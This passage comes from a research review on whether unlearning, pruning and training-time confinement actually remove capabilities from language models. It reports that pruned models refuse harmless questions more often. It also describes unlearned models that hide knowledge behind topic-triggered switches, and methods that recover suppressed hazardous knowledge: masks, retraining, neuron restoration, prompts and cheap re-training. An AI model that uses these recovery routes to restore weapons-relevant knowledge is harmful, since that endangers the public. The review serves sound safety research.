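Random guessing between two answers is right half the time, so translation's 57.5% is close to chance. The published percentages fit a test of 40 pairs, on which the score fell from 33 to 23. Random guessing would score 23 or more fairly often. By this measure, the model can no longer distinguish right translations from wrong ones.

On maths, the edited model scored 0%. It preferred the wrong answer every time, so it can probably still tell right answers from wrong ones, unless the wrong answers share some superficial trait. The loss function helps explain this. Fu and colleagues describe it as closing the gap between the two answers, but as written, it keeps falling after the gap has closed, so training rewards the model for preferring the wrong answer. Of the 18 tasks on which the original model scored above 50%, seven fell below 50%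 after editing.

Chance is not a reliable floor on every task either, because the original model already preferred the wrong answer more often than not on six of the 24. On summarisation, it chose the right answer only 23.5% of the time. A preference between two words also depends on how common they are and how well they fit the prompt, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the skill is absent.

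The larger problem is that choosing between "chat" and "chien" is a small part of translation. A translator has to work out what a sentence means, find words for it in another language and put them in a grammatical order. An edit could make the model equally likely to choose either word in a pair and leave most of this ability intact. Scores for written answers could have shown whether this happened, but Fu and colleagues report only their average over 24 tasks. Translation is one of the 24, so its score could fall to zero and lower the average by at most about 0.04.

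Editing a model's weights can raise its score on a task without improving its skill. In *Scalpel and Brush* (Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent edited the weights of a small maths model to raise its BLEU score on differential equations. BLEU measures how closely the text of an answer matches a reference. The agent changed at most 0.0084% of the weights and raised the score on second-order equations by 24% to 32%. But when the researchers substituted the solutions back into the equations, the share of correct ones had not improved. The edits had only brought the model's notation closer to the reference answers'. An edit that lowers a score could likewise change how the model writes its answers more than its ability to solve the problems.

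A convincing test of a lost skill would therefore use several formats and include tasks that require the model to produce the whole answer. The test of Llama's maths heads comes closer to this standard than the test of SCALPEL's translation edit, because removing the heads lowered performance on both word problems and plain arithmetic.

### The weights behind harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, studied a broader ability, that of writing a useful answer to a harmful request. They estimated the importance of each weight w from the product

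w × ∂L/∂w

where L is the loss on an example. Apart from its sign, this approximates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. They selected the weights that most supported harmful answers, excluded those that were also important for ordinary tasks, and set the remaining ones to zero.

Pruning set only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights to zero, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. In three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, it greatly reduced harmful answers, even in tests that bypassed the models' refusals. When the pruned models could not refuse, they often wrote incoherent text. Setting the same number of similar weights, chosen at random, to zero had almost no effect.

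Editing weights selected using one type of harm also reduced harmful answers of other, unrelated types. The weights for different types of harm overlapped substantially with each other but hardly at all with those for answering trivia questions. Harmful answers on very different topics therefore seem to depend partly on the same small set of weights.

Scores on knowledge, maths and coding mostly held up. Instruction following declined the most, partly because the pruned models became too cautious. For example, they refused harmless questions about personal finance more often. Some of the deleted weights apparently help prevent refusals.

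After pruning, the models could still recognise a harmful request and explain what was wrong with it, and training on a few harmful examples largely restored their ability to answer such requests. Orgad and colleagues conclude that pruning disrupts the production of harmful answers but leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place, which this report calls suppression.

The same method did not separate factual recall from the ability to write harmful answers. When the researchers used it to prune the weights that support answers to trivia questions, factual accuracy declined roughly in proportion to that ability. They suggest that factual recall relies on general language circuits. Some overlap is expected anyway, because a harmful answer must also contain facts to be useful.

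The separation was much clearer in models after safety training than before it. In OLMo 3 7B, whose developers published intermediate versions, it emerged gradually and became pronounced after the stage that trains the model to prefer some answers to others. Safety training may therefore have concentrated this behaviour in fewer weights. If so, how separable a skill is depends partly on how developers train the model. Some developers try to build separate modules from the start.

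### Superposition and shared circuitry

A model represents many more features than its vectors have dimensions, so the features cannot all be at right angles to each other. Researchers call this superposition. As a result, a single neuron or attention head often takes part in several unrelated tasks, which limits how selective any edit can be.

Suppose that three skills each depend on one direction in a two-dimensional space, and that these directions are spaced evenly, 120 degrees apart:

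a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87)

Removing skill a by deleting everything along its direction sets the first number of every vector to zero. The direction for b becomes (0, 0.87) and the direction for c becomes (0, −0.87). Each has lost only 13% of its length, so benchmarks that test one skill at a time might show little damage. But the two now point in exactly opposite directions, so they cancel out in a task that needs both equally, which those benchmarks would not detect.

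Real models have thousands of dimensions, so their features can be much closer to perpendicular and interfere less. Training may also affect how much they overlap. Pochinkov and Schoots cite earlier evidence that dropout reduces superposition, which fits their finding that skills were easier to separate in models trained with dropout.

Even without superposition, skills would share weights because they are built from common parts. To solve a word problem about apples, a model has to read the question, keep track of who has how many, do the sum and write out the answer. Only the sum is specific to arithmetic. Removing the common parts would damage other skills too, as the universal heads show, but an edit that spares them leaves most of what the skill needs.

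This is compatible with the evidence that skills are separable. A skill can depend on a few components that little else uses, even if it shares most of its components with other skills. Removing those few is enough to stop the model from using the skill, which explains how five heads, or at most about a thousandth of a percent of the weights, can have such a large and selective effect. However, such an edit removes only the part that is unique to the skill. Bair and colleagues and Orgad and colleagues both found that the parts they identified could not perform the task on their own.

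### Which skills can be separated

| Capability | How separable | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and maths word problems | Largely | Five heads cause large losses on two kinds of test, with little effect on general scores |
| Writing harmful answers | Largely, in models with safety training | A tiny set of weights matters across types of harm, but pruning it causes excess refusals |
| Coding | Partly | Separates from general text better than Python does from other code; results vary widely between models |
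| Choosing the translation of a word | Largely, on paired answers | Preference falls close to chance with no rise in perplexity |
| Factual recall and hazardous knowledge | Poorly | Pruning for recall damages other abilities; no small set of heads holds the hazardous knowledge in Llama 3.1 8B |
| Understanding and generating language | Poorly | SCALPEL barely affects the first and greatly raises perplexity when aimed at the second |

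The skills in the upper rows have steps that ordinary text rarely requires, such as combining two numbers. Generating language has no such step, because every other task with a written answer depends on it. Coding falls in between because programs have their own syntax but also contain English names, comments and logic.

By this reasoning, translating whole passages should be much harder to remove than the word-pair results suggest, because it combines understanding one language with writing another, and SCALPEL could not isolate either understanding or generation. The parts specific to translation might be the links between words and phrases in the two languages. Even if an edit broke those links, the model could still read and write both languages, so it might still translate by working out what a passage means and writing that in the other language.

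## After an edit or unlearning, is the capability gone or only hidden?

To test whether a capability was removed or only suppressed, researchers intervene in the altered model a second time and check whether the lost answers come back. The intervention must contain no information about those answers, so that any the model regains must still have been in its weights.

### One mask that reverses many edits

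Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to ROME and MEMIT in *One Mask to Rule Them All*. They asked whether edits of different facts all depend on the same few weights. To find such weights, they trained a mask that assigns a 0 or a 1 to every weight in the edited matrix. Applying the mask sets the weights marked 0 to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

For ROME, they trained a single mask on 3,000 separate edits from CounterFact. The training favoured masks that made the original answer more probable than the inserted one, deleted few weights, and kept the model's predictions close to the original model's. They then applied the mask to edits of facts it had not been trained on.

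| Edit | Share of the layer's weights deleted | Training edits reversed | Unseen edits reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% |
| ROME, Llama 3.2 3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% |
| ROME, Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3.2 3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% |

An edit counts as reversed if the original answer is again more probable than the inserted one. Before masking, at most 7.2% of the edits met this criterion. For 60% to 78% of unseen edits, the masked model's most probable answer matched the unedited model's. The unseen facts involved the same ten relations as the training facts, so the mask could have learned which answers are common, but that is unlikely to explain so many exact matches.

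ROME's formula makes this result less surprising. ROME adds a rank-one change to the original matrix, so the original is still there in the sum. It also multiplies every key by the same matrix C⁻¹, which may concentrate the changes for different facts on the same weights. Deleting those weights would then remove most of the change and leave most of the original.

Holmov and colleagues suggest that the edit overwhelms the original fact instead of overwriting it, and that attention carries the effect. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit made the edited layer's push towards the answer about 35 times as strong as normal. Attention in later layers passed this signal on, while the later MLP layers contributed much as before. The mask removed the surge in attention.

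They also kept the mask in place while ROME made new edits, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that edits depend on these weights, although more than a third of the edits succeeded without them. The mask doesn't restore the original model exactly. On Llama, MEMIT raised perplexity from 9.5 to 10.8, and the mask raised it further, to 12.5.

Edited models can also revert without anyone changing their weights. Holmov and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Xie and colleagues found that adversarial prompts can bring back the original answer. If the original fact is still stored, that would also help explain why edits often fail to carry over to related facts.

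### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger built their test of unlearning on the same principle. They split the facts that unlearning was supposed to remove from a model into two groups, chosen so that the second could not be inferred from the first. They then retrained the model on the first group and tested it on the second.

Suppose the facts are the founding years of unrelated organisations. Learning that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 doesn't help a model work out when a particular football club was founded. Retraining on some of the years may undo whatever stops the model from answering such questions, but it can't supply the years left out of the retraining. If the model had really lost those years, its accuracy on four-option questions about them would stay near 25% however long the retraining lasted.

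The models' scores rose far above that. Accuracy on the second group returned to 88% of its level before unlearning, according to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on later research. Most of the information had therefore survived.

A score that stays low after retraining is less informative than one that rises, because the information may be gone or the retraining may have failed to reach it. The design also doesn't transfer to skills such as multiplication. Practising some multiplications teaches a procedure that works on others, so the problems can't be split into two independent halves.

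### The noise that RMU adds

RMU trains a model to replace its internal state with a large random vector when it reads hazardous text. Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, examined its effect on Zephyr 7B. When the model read a hazardous prompt, the vectors in its residual stream became much larger at layer 8, and it wrote gibberish. RMU seemed to be adding so much noise to the stream on these prompts that the later layers couldn't handle it.

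The two researchers estimated the direction of the noise for each of the two subjects and prevented the model from writing along it. The model then produced coherent text again. It also regained about 71% of the points it had lost on WMDP's biology questions and 45% of those on cybersecurity. Based on the scores RMU's developers published, the repaired model would score about 54% on biology and 35% on cybersecurity.

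This intervention removes the same direction whatever the question, so it can't indicate which of four options is correct. The points the model regained must have come from knowledge that RMU left in the weights.

The points it did not regain are harder to interpret. When asked about drug resistance in a flu virus, the repaired model replied fluently that none was known, whereas the original had given a specific answer. Arditi and Chughtai suspect that some neurons that used to help with these topics lost that function when RMU turned them into sources of noise, but their first experiments were inconclusive. Some of the missing knowledge may also be hidden in a way that this intervention doesn't undo.

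RMU may work differently from teaching a model to refuse. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* tests whether the two share a mechanism. The experiment worked properly on only one model, which used a variant called ILU-RMU. No knowledge came back in that model, which suggests that the mechanisms are separate.

### Twenty-three models that had unlearned cybersecurity

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's Fellows Program, extends this kind of analysis to many more methods. Shone and Dunlap studied publicly available models that had undergone unlearning of the hazardous cybersecurity knowledge in WMDP, comparing individual neurons before and after fine-tuning. They conclude that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

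新智元 reports that Shone and Dunlap tested 23 unlearned models on the benchmark's 1,987 cybersecurity questions. Models are usually scored on which of the letters A to D they pick, and by this measure some were close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap also compared the probabilities that each model gave to the text of the answers, without the letters. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer still ranked first on most of the questions that the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

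The two measures can disagree because picking a letter takes an extra step. After the model identifies the right answer, it has to match that answer to its letter. An unlearning method that disrupts this step, as removing one attention head seemed to do in Llama 3.2 3B, can do very well on the standard test while leaving the knowledge intact.

Ranking the right answer first on most questions is well above the 25% expected from a random ranking, but a model without the knowledge might also score above 25%. Some right answers sound more plausible than the alternatives. The original model probably got many of those questions right, so they would be over-represented among the questions that counted. A filtered reference model would show how much of the score comes from plausibility. Without one, what happened inside the models is better evidence.

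### A switch triggered by the topic

Shone and Dunlap found two main ways the knowledge was hidden. The first resembles a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes a model's behaviour whenever a certain trigger appears in the text. In these models, the trigger is text about cybersecurity. Reading it disrupts the model's internal computation, much as RMU's flooding of the residual stream does. The model works normally on other text.

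According to 新智元, the methods that looked most successful on the standard test were of this type. This is a problem for anyone who uses that test to choose a method. The ideal result is a score near chance on the hazardous subject and no change elsewhere, and a switch that responds to the subject can produce this result without removing anything.

A switch also depends on detecting the subject, so the model must keep enough knowledge of cybersecurity to identify text about it. The switch may therefore be unreliable on text that only touches on the subject. Removing the capability would avoid this weakness, since there would be nothing left to switch off.

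### A block near the output

The second way of hiding knowledge acts late in the computation. Models treated with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR seemed to compute the right answer partway through their layers and then suppress it in the last ones. Certain neurons that are normally active on all kinds of text had become 3 to 50 times as active, and up to several hundred times as active with TAR.

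TAR relied on the same late block as gradient ascent, only more strongly, even though it simulates an attacker's retraining to make the unlearning last. These methods' training objectives may be part of the reason. Gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of particular text, and changing the last steps before the output is enough to do that.

*Erase or Hide?* reports a similar effect, in which widely used unlearning methods create what it calls spurious unlearning neurons. These neurons hide the target knowledge by counteracting it, but leave it in the model. The paper proposes a method named Ssiuu, which penalises this counteracting effect during unlearning so that the method has to weaken the knowledge itself.

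### What brought the answers back

Shone and Dunlap found that unlearning with K-FADE or CUT shifted the model's internal state in one common direction on cybersecurity questions. When they removed only this shift, the model ranked the right answer first on 72% to 84% of questions, up from 32% to 47%. As with RMU, a shift that is the same for every question can't contain the individual answers.

This result suggests that the number of models with hidden knowledge is probably higher than 14. If the shares refer to the same questions as before, the K-FADE and CUT models ranked the right answer first less than half the time. They would then be among the nine models that seemed to have forgotten even on the stricter test, yet they still held most of the answers.

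In several models, restoring a few dozen neurons to their state before unlearning made some of the suppressed answers rank first again. Each model has about 460,000 neurons, so this is around one in ten thousand. The objection that the recovery method supplies the answers is stronger here, because the restored neurons came from the original model and could have reintroduced some knowledge.

In the companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) switched neurons off to see how many it takes to make a model get a fact wrong. For 15 of the 18 facts they tested, it took between 44 and 273 neurons, as 新智元 reports. A few dozen neurons are therefore unlikely to have carried the answers to many separate questions. More plausibly, they had been blocking answers stored elsewhere.

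The companion study also gives an example of a model losing a fact. After the researchers intervened on the neurons involved in recalling that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. It had lost the specific answer and answered from what it still knew about the question. In most of the unlearned cybersecurity models, by contrast, the original answer still had the highest probability.

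Real removal would have to deal with neurons that serve several subjects. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has one clear function, raising the probability of "John", but it does this for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the writer of the fourth Gospel. Removing it to erase knowledge of hacking tools would also weaken an answer about the Bible.

The study covers only one subject and existing models, and some of the 23 models may share a method, so 14 of 23 is not the share of methods that fail. The study also can't establish that the remaining models removed anything. It does show that a benchmark score is poor evidence of removal, since the internal evidence contradicted some of the best scores.

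### Strategic prompts

Studying a model's internals requires access to its weights. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, asked what someone could recover with prompts alone. Microsoft Research published their summary for a general audience, *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, on 30 November 2026.

Researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on TOFU's questions and answers about invented authors, then used four methods to make it forget two of those authors. One method, AltPO, lowers the probability of the true answer and raises that of a plausible substitute. They first measured forget quality, which compares the model's behaviour on the forgotten authors with that of a reference model trained only on the others. A value near 1 means the comparison detects almost no difference. They then tried eight styles of prompt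 on each of the 40 questions about the forgotten authors, using a second model to rewrite unsuccessful prompts. A third model scored how much of the true answer each reply revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

| Method | Forget quality | Replies counted as recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
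| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

Unlearning seems to have made hardly any difference to a determined user, but the recovery rates are compared only with those of the model before unlearning. The reference model that never saw the two authors would be a better baseline. It too might often score above 0.2, since Hossain and Kagal's reference model reproduced many words of the true answers without knowing them.

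The paper's main example has the same problem. The model treated with SimNPO correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, but anyone would guess that from his name. When a person checked ten of the replies, the automatic verdict was right on seven. It had counted two wrong answers as recoveries and missed one actual recovery. Even "direct" prompts had recovery rates of 77.5% to 82.5%, which is hard to reconcile with near-perfect forget quality unless a reply can pass the threshold without much knowledge.

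The differences between prompt styles are more informative because they don't depend on the missing baseline. Recovery under NPO ranged from 47.5% with multiple-choice prompts to 87.5% with prompts that imitated system instructions. If the model had lost the information, recovery should not depend so much on the framing, although some formats may make guessing or partial answers easier. Plain translations of the questions into seven other languages had a recovery rate of only 2.95%, but that test counted shared words instead of using the scoring model, so its rate is not comparable with the others.

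### Watching knowledge return in a small network

Nobody can identify all the weights that store a concept in a large language model, but Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used networks small enough to make this possible. Each network has two layers and receives a list of inputs that are either on or off. It learns to answer yes if every input in at least one of several groups is on. One group might be inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15. Each group, or clause, stands for a concept, and the researchers can see how the first layer's weights store it.

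They erased one target clause by gradient ascent, by subtracting a task vector, or by distillation, in which a student network learned to imitate the original on data without that clause. They tuned each method until the network no longer recognised the target but still recognised the other clauses. Then they retrained the networks for up to 60 passes through the data. The table shows the median number of passes before a network again recognised the target in 80% of the cases where it was present.

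| Method | Retrained on the target | Retrained on all clauses | Retrained only on other clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37, but 54% of networks never recovered |
| Task vector | 10 | 10 | 14, but 17% never recovered |
| Distillation | 17 | Never | Never |

The last column shows that retraining on other clauses often brought back the target, although the data contained no examples of it and the clauses had no inputs in common. After gradient ascent and task-vector subtraction, the weights that encoded the target still pointed in almost the same direction as before, and the researchers could still read the erased clause in the network. After distillation, the corresponding weights were roughly at right angles to the originals.

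The 80% criterion doesn't count false alarms, so a network that output yes for every input would pass. But the distilled networks failed, and they should have passed too if retraining had only made the networks output yes more often.

Kodama and colleagues considered two explanations for the recovery. Erasure might have moved the weights so little that almost any disturbance could undo it, or retraining might specifically reverse the erasure. They measured how much of the weights' movement during retraining lay along the line they had followed during erasure, and found that on average it was between 91% and 100%. This favours the second explanation, because random drift would have gone in many other directions. The measurement alone doesn't show whether the weights moved back along that line or further out, but the return of the clause suggests they moved back.

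In these networks, a concept can disappear completely from the answers while the weights barely change. The networks are far simpler than a language model, and whether language models behave the same way is an open question.

### When suppression is enough

Whether hidden knowledge matters depends on what users can do with the model. Users who can only send prompts to a model on a company's servers can't reset neurons or cancel a shift in the residual stream. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) finds retraining much more effective than prompts at recovering unlearned material. A company that keeps the weights private and doesn't let users fine-tune the model therefore prevents them from using the more effective method, even if its unlearning only suppresses the knowledge.

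Some companies let customers fine-tune their models. RMU's developers planned for these companies to apply unlearning after the customer's fine-tuning and before deploying the model. One developer explained this in a reply to Arditi and Chughtai, welcomed the broader tests, and wondered whether RMU should count as unlearning or as a robust kind of refusal.

This plan depends on the order of its steps. According to the same reply, Fabien Roger found that fine-tuning on a little unrelated text can restore performance on WMDP. If a company unlearned first and let customers fine-tune afterwards, a customer with no interest in weapons could bring back the knowledge by accident. The small networks that recovered a clause while training on other clauses behaved the same way.

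In the same discussion, refusal is compared to a classifier placed in front of a model, which a clever prompt can fool, whereas unlearning is supposed to interfere with the ability itself. Shone and Dunlap's results make this distinction less clear, because a switch that disrupts the computation only when the topic is cybersecurity also depends on classifying the text correctly. The main difference is that the model then produces nonsense or a wrong answer instead of politely refusing.

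Suppression is therefore reasonable as one safeguard among several for a model that stays on a company's servers, where the company can also monitor requests and withdraw access. It gives much less protection for an open-weight model because anyone can retrain it.

### Do some methods last longer?

In the results so far, some methods resist recovery better than others. After Arditi and Chughtai removed the noise from RMU, 29% of the loss in biology performance and 55% of the loss in cybersecurity performance remained. PISCES and EMBER, which edit the representation of a subject directly, also reduced how much Llama recovered after retraining, though it still recovered a good deal. In the small networks, the removal lasted longer with distillation than with the two methods that adjusted the existing weights.

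One reason a capability may be hidden rather than removed is what the method trains for. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* argues that methods such as DPO, which rely on ordinary gradient training alone, only deactivate unwanted capabilities. It lists three kinds of alternative: disrupting the model's internal activations, simulating an attacker who tries to relearn the knowledge, and finding and deleting harmful neurons or directions. RMU is an example of the first and TAR of the second, but the evidence for hiding covers both, so a method designed to remove a capability may still only hide it.

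Durability doesn't prove removal either, because an unlearning method could make knowledge hard to relearn by damaging the model's ability to learn. In a possible sign of this, the distilled networks failed to relearn the target even when its examples were in the training data. The original network had learned every clause from that same data, so not knowing the target may not fully explain the failure. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the distilled network had organised its weights around the other clauses, which made it hard to add another.

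### Relearning and related knowledge

Critics of relearning tests can also object that a model may relearn a subject quickly even if its knowledge of that subject was truly removed. A model that has lost virology but kept cell biology retains knowledge of proteins, how cells copy DNA and how scientists write about experiments. Because this related knowledge was not a target for removal, the model still has it and will learn virology much faster than a model with no knowledge of biology.

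The objection doesn't affect Deeb and Roger's result, provided their two groups of facts are independent, because a model can't infer an arbitrary date from general knowledge. It is stronger for subjects in which some facts can be inferred from others. Someone who relearns how one virus enters a cell can often work out something about related viruses, so a model could recover part of the field in the same way. The objection applies to almost any relearning test for skills, because practice on some cases always helps with others.

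A filtered reference model can settle it, provided its training data included cell biology but no virology. Researchers would retrain the original, the unlearned model and the reference on the same virology text and test all three on questions that the text does not answer. The reference's score shows how far related knowledge alone can take a model. If O, U and F are the scores of the original, unlearned and filtered models after retraining, a simple measure of what unlearning left behind is

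hidden share = (U − F) / (O − F)

In the invented virology example from the start of this report, the hidden share is (76 − 36) / (81 − 36), or 89%, for the hiding edit and about zero for the removing edit. The hidden share would also be zero for a model that relearned quickly but no faster than the reference, and the objection would be correct for that model.

If the filter also removed harmless biology, the reference model would learn virology too slowly, and the unlearned model would seem to retain more hidden knowledge than it does. If unlearning damaged the model's ability to learn, hidden knowledge could appear to have been removed. To check for such damage, researchers could also retrain the three models on a subject that neither the filter nor the unlearning touched, such as a little-known language. If the unlearned model learns that subject more slowly than the other two, its slow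 relearning of virology is not evidence that the virology knowledge is gone.

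## Does removal work better when a capability is confined during training?

In the LACUNA experiment, the most precise update changed only the weights that stored the target knowledge, but it needed a record of which weights those were. Gradient routing and its successors create such a record by controlling which weights learn from which text during training. The final edit then simply deletes those weights. The main alternative is data filtering, which keeps the target out of the training data and produces the filtered reference model that other methods try to match.

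### What data filtering achieves

O'Brien and colleagues filtered biology text in up to two steps. A language model first drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents in the WMDP biology forget set, and the filter flagged the 8.4% of pretraining documents that contained enough of these terms. A small classifier, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, could then judge the flagged documents. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document.

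The filtered models scored near chance on WMDP's biology questions when they had to answer without seeing the options, and they showed no loss in other abilities. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of related biology text. By contrast, circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's activations when it detects the target topic, quickly lost its effect even when the researchers retrained the model on unrelated Wikipedia text. The same retraining did not raise the filtered models' biology scores, because they had no hidden knowledge to uncover.

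Filtering sometimes has a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to random guessing, while the models kept their useful abilities.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026) tested filtering on models that learn to predict missing amino acids in a protein's sequence. Biologists use these models to estimate the effects of mutations. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. They scored each model by how well its ranking of mutations matched laboratory results,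 where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Between the smallest and largest models, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. On other proteins, the score rose by about 0.23 with or without filtering.

Filtering was therefore selective, and more effective in larger models, but cheap to reverse. Further training on the missing viral proteins restored the lost performance at every model size, using at most 1.4 billion tokens, compared with 315 billion in the original training. For the largest model, this cost less than $80 in computing time. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that one of the long retraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 if the attacker already had suitable text.

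The experiment included only one model for each combination of size and filter, and most of the measured loss came from one family, the retroviruses. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* also reports that fine-tuning can quickly restore filtered knowledge in some biological models.

Quick recovery means something different here than it does for an unlearned model. The filtered protein models were never trained on the viral proteins, so the $80 is the cost of training a model on them for the first time when it has already been trained on other proteins. Even complete removal can give little protection if the capability is cheap to learn and the data are public.

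Filtering depends on accurate labels and yields one fixed set of capabilities per training run. Confinement is meant to address both of these practical weaknesses. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier finds 98% of the hazardous biology documents, but that more than half of the documents it flags are harmless. Rathi and Radford found that filtering can tolerate noisy labels if the developer uses enough computation in training.

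### Gradient routing

During training, a model's errors produce a signal that travels backwards through the network, and each weight changes according to the signal it receives. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) multiplies this signal by a mask at chosen points. A value of 1 lets the signal through and 0 blocks it. The mask depends on the text, so the developer can decide which parts of the network learn from which text. The mask doesn't change the forward computation, in which the model makes its predictions.

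They applied this to removal in three steps:

1. **Expand.** Add extra neurons to some of the model's layers.
2. **Route.** Train the model from scratch, but on chosen words in the target texts, let the original neurons in those layers learn little or nothing.
3. **Ablate.** Delete the extra neurons, then train briefly on other text to repair the damage.

The first target was children's stories that mention forests, trees or woodland, which made up a fifth of the training data for a model with 28 million parameters. When every such story had a label, data filtering resisted retraining best. Gradient routing did only about as well as RMU, after allowing for the general damage it caused. When some of the labels were missing, gradient routing beat filtering both before and after retraining on 64 of the target stories. However, it worsened performance on the other stories, and this harm grew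 with the amount of text routed.

### Absorption

Gradient routing can beat filtering even when both use the same labels. Filtering treats an unlabelled forest story as ordinary text, so the whole model learns from it. Cloud and colleagues propose that under gradient routing, the extra neurons absorb much of what the model learns from such a story. Training on the labelled stories first makes these neurons useful for detecting and predicting forest text. The neurons are also active when the model reads an unlabelled forest story, and they help it predict the text, so the errors are smaller and the other weights have less to learn.

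In another experiment, the researchers routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the residual stream. After training, that dimension was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. The explanation for absorption requires the reserved neurons to help process unlabelled text. As expected, DEMix, an older design that activates only one module per layer at a time, showed no absorption.

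A test on a model with 700 million parameters gave a less clear result. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology papers, but by even more, 1.94, on general web text. After a brief repair on web text and retraining on two of the biology papers, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03 above on web text. The difference suggests that the deletion removed some virology knowledge, though retraining on two papers is a very weak attempt to recover it.

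### Selective Gradient Masking

Shilov and colleagues changed where the mask acts. Blocking the backward signal at a neuron also distorts the updates to earlier weights, and it still lets target text change some weights that it should not. Their method, Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), computes all the gradients normally and then discards the updates to the wrong weights. It reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons for the target and treats three kinds of text differently:

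| Text | Weights used for prediction | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as other | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The second rule teaches the model to manage without the reserved weights, so deleting them later does less harm.

The researchers first trained a model with 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 neurons in each layer. They then withheld the labels from some of the Spanish text and measured how much Spanish leaked into the other weights:

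leakage = (Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens)

With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, the model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7%. Data filtering has 100% leakage by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from every document the filter misses. Leakage after deletion fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

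Shilov and colleagues also found direct evidence for absorption. Unmasked Spanish text given to the trained model produced larger relative updates in the reserved weights than in the others. However, the method made the model somewhat worse at English. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model predicted English about as well as a filtered model that had completed only 80% of its training.

The withheld labels were chosen at random, whereas a real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text. A second experiment targeted biology in a 254-million-parameter model, using the labels that Wikipedia's own classifier gives to articles. Articles on other subjects also contain some biology, so Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict one also removed those on medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

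SGTM left the model worse at biology than either filter did. On related subjects, the model did better than with the strict filter and worse than with the weak one. Its loss on general subjects was slightly higher than without any removal, as if it had been trained with 5% or 6% less computation.

The researchers then retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything:

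| Method | Steps to recover biology |
|---|---|
| RMU | 50 |
| Weak filter | 325 |
| Strict filter | 350 |
| SGTM | 350 |

The large gap between RMU and the other methods matters more than SGTM's small lead over the weak filter, which may partly reflect SGTM's poorer general performance. When Shilov and colleagues trained the weakly filtered model less, so that both models started with the same general loss, their recovery curves converged in the later stages.

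### GRAM

SGTM produces two versions of a model, one with the target capability and one without. A developer may want more versions, such as one with virology for a biosecurity laboratory and another with cybersecurity for a security company. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) introduces gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) for this purpose. The company AE Studio did the work in collaboration with Anthropic.

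GRAM adds extra neurons to every MLP layer, in a separate group, or module, for each sensitive domain. The layer's output for an input x is

output = core(x) + m₁E₁(x) + m₂E₂(x) + …

Here core(x) is the output of the ordinary neurons, and Eᵢ(x) is the output of module i. Each mᵢ is 1 if module i is on and 0 if the developer has deleted it.

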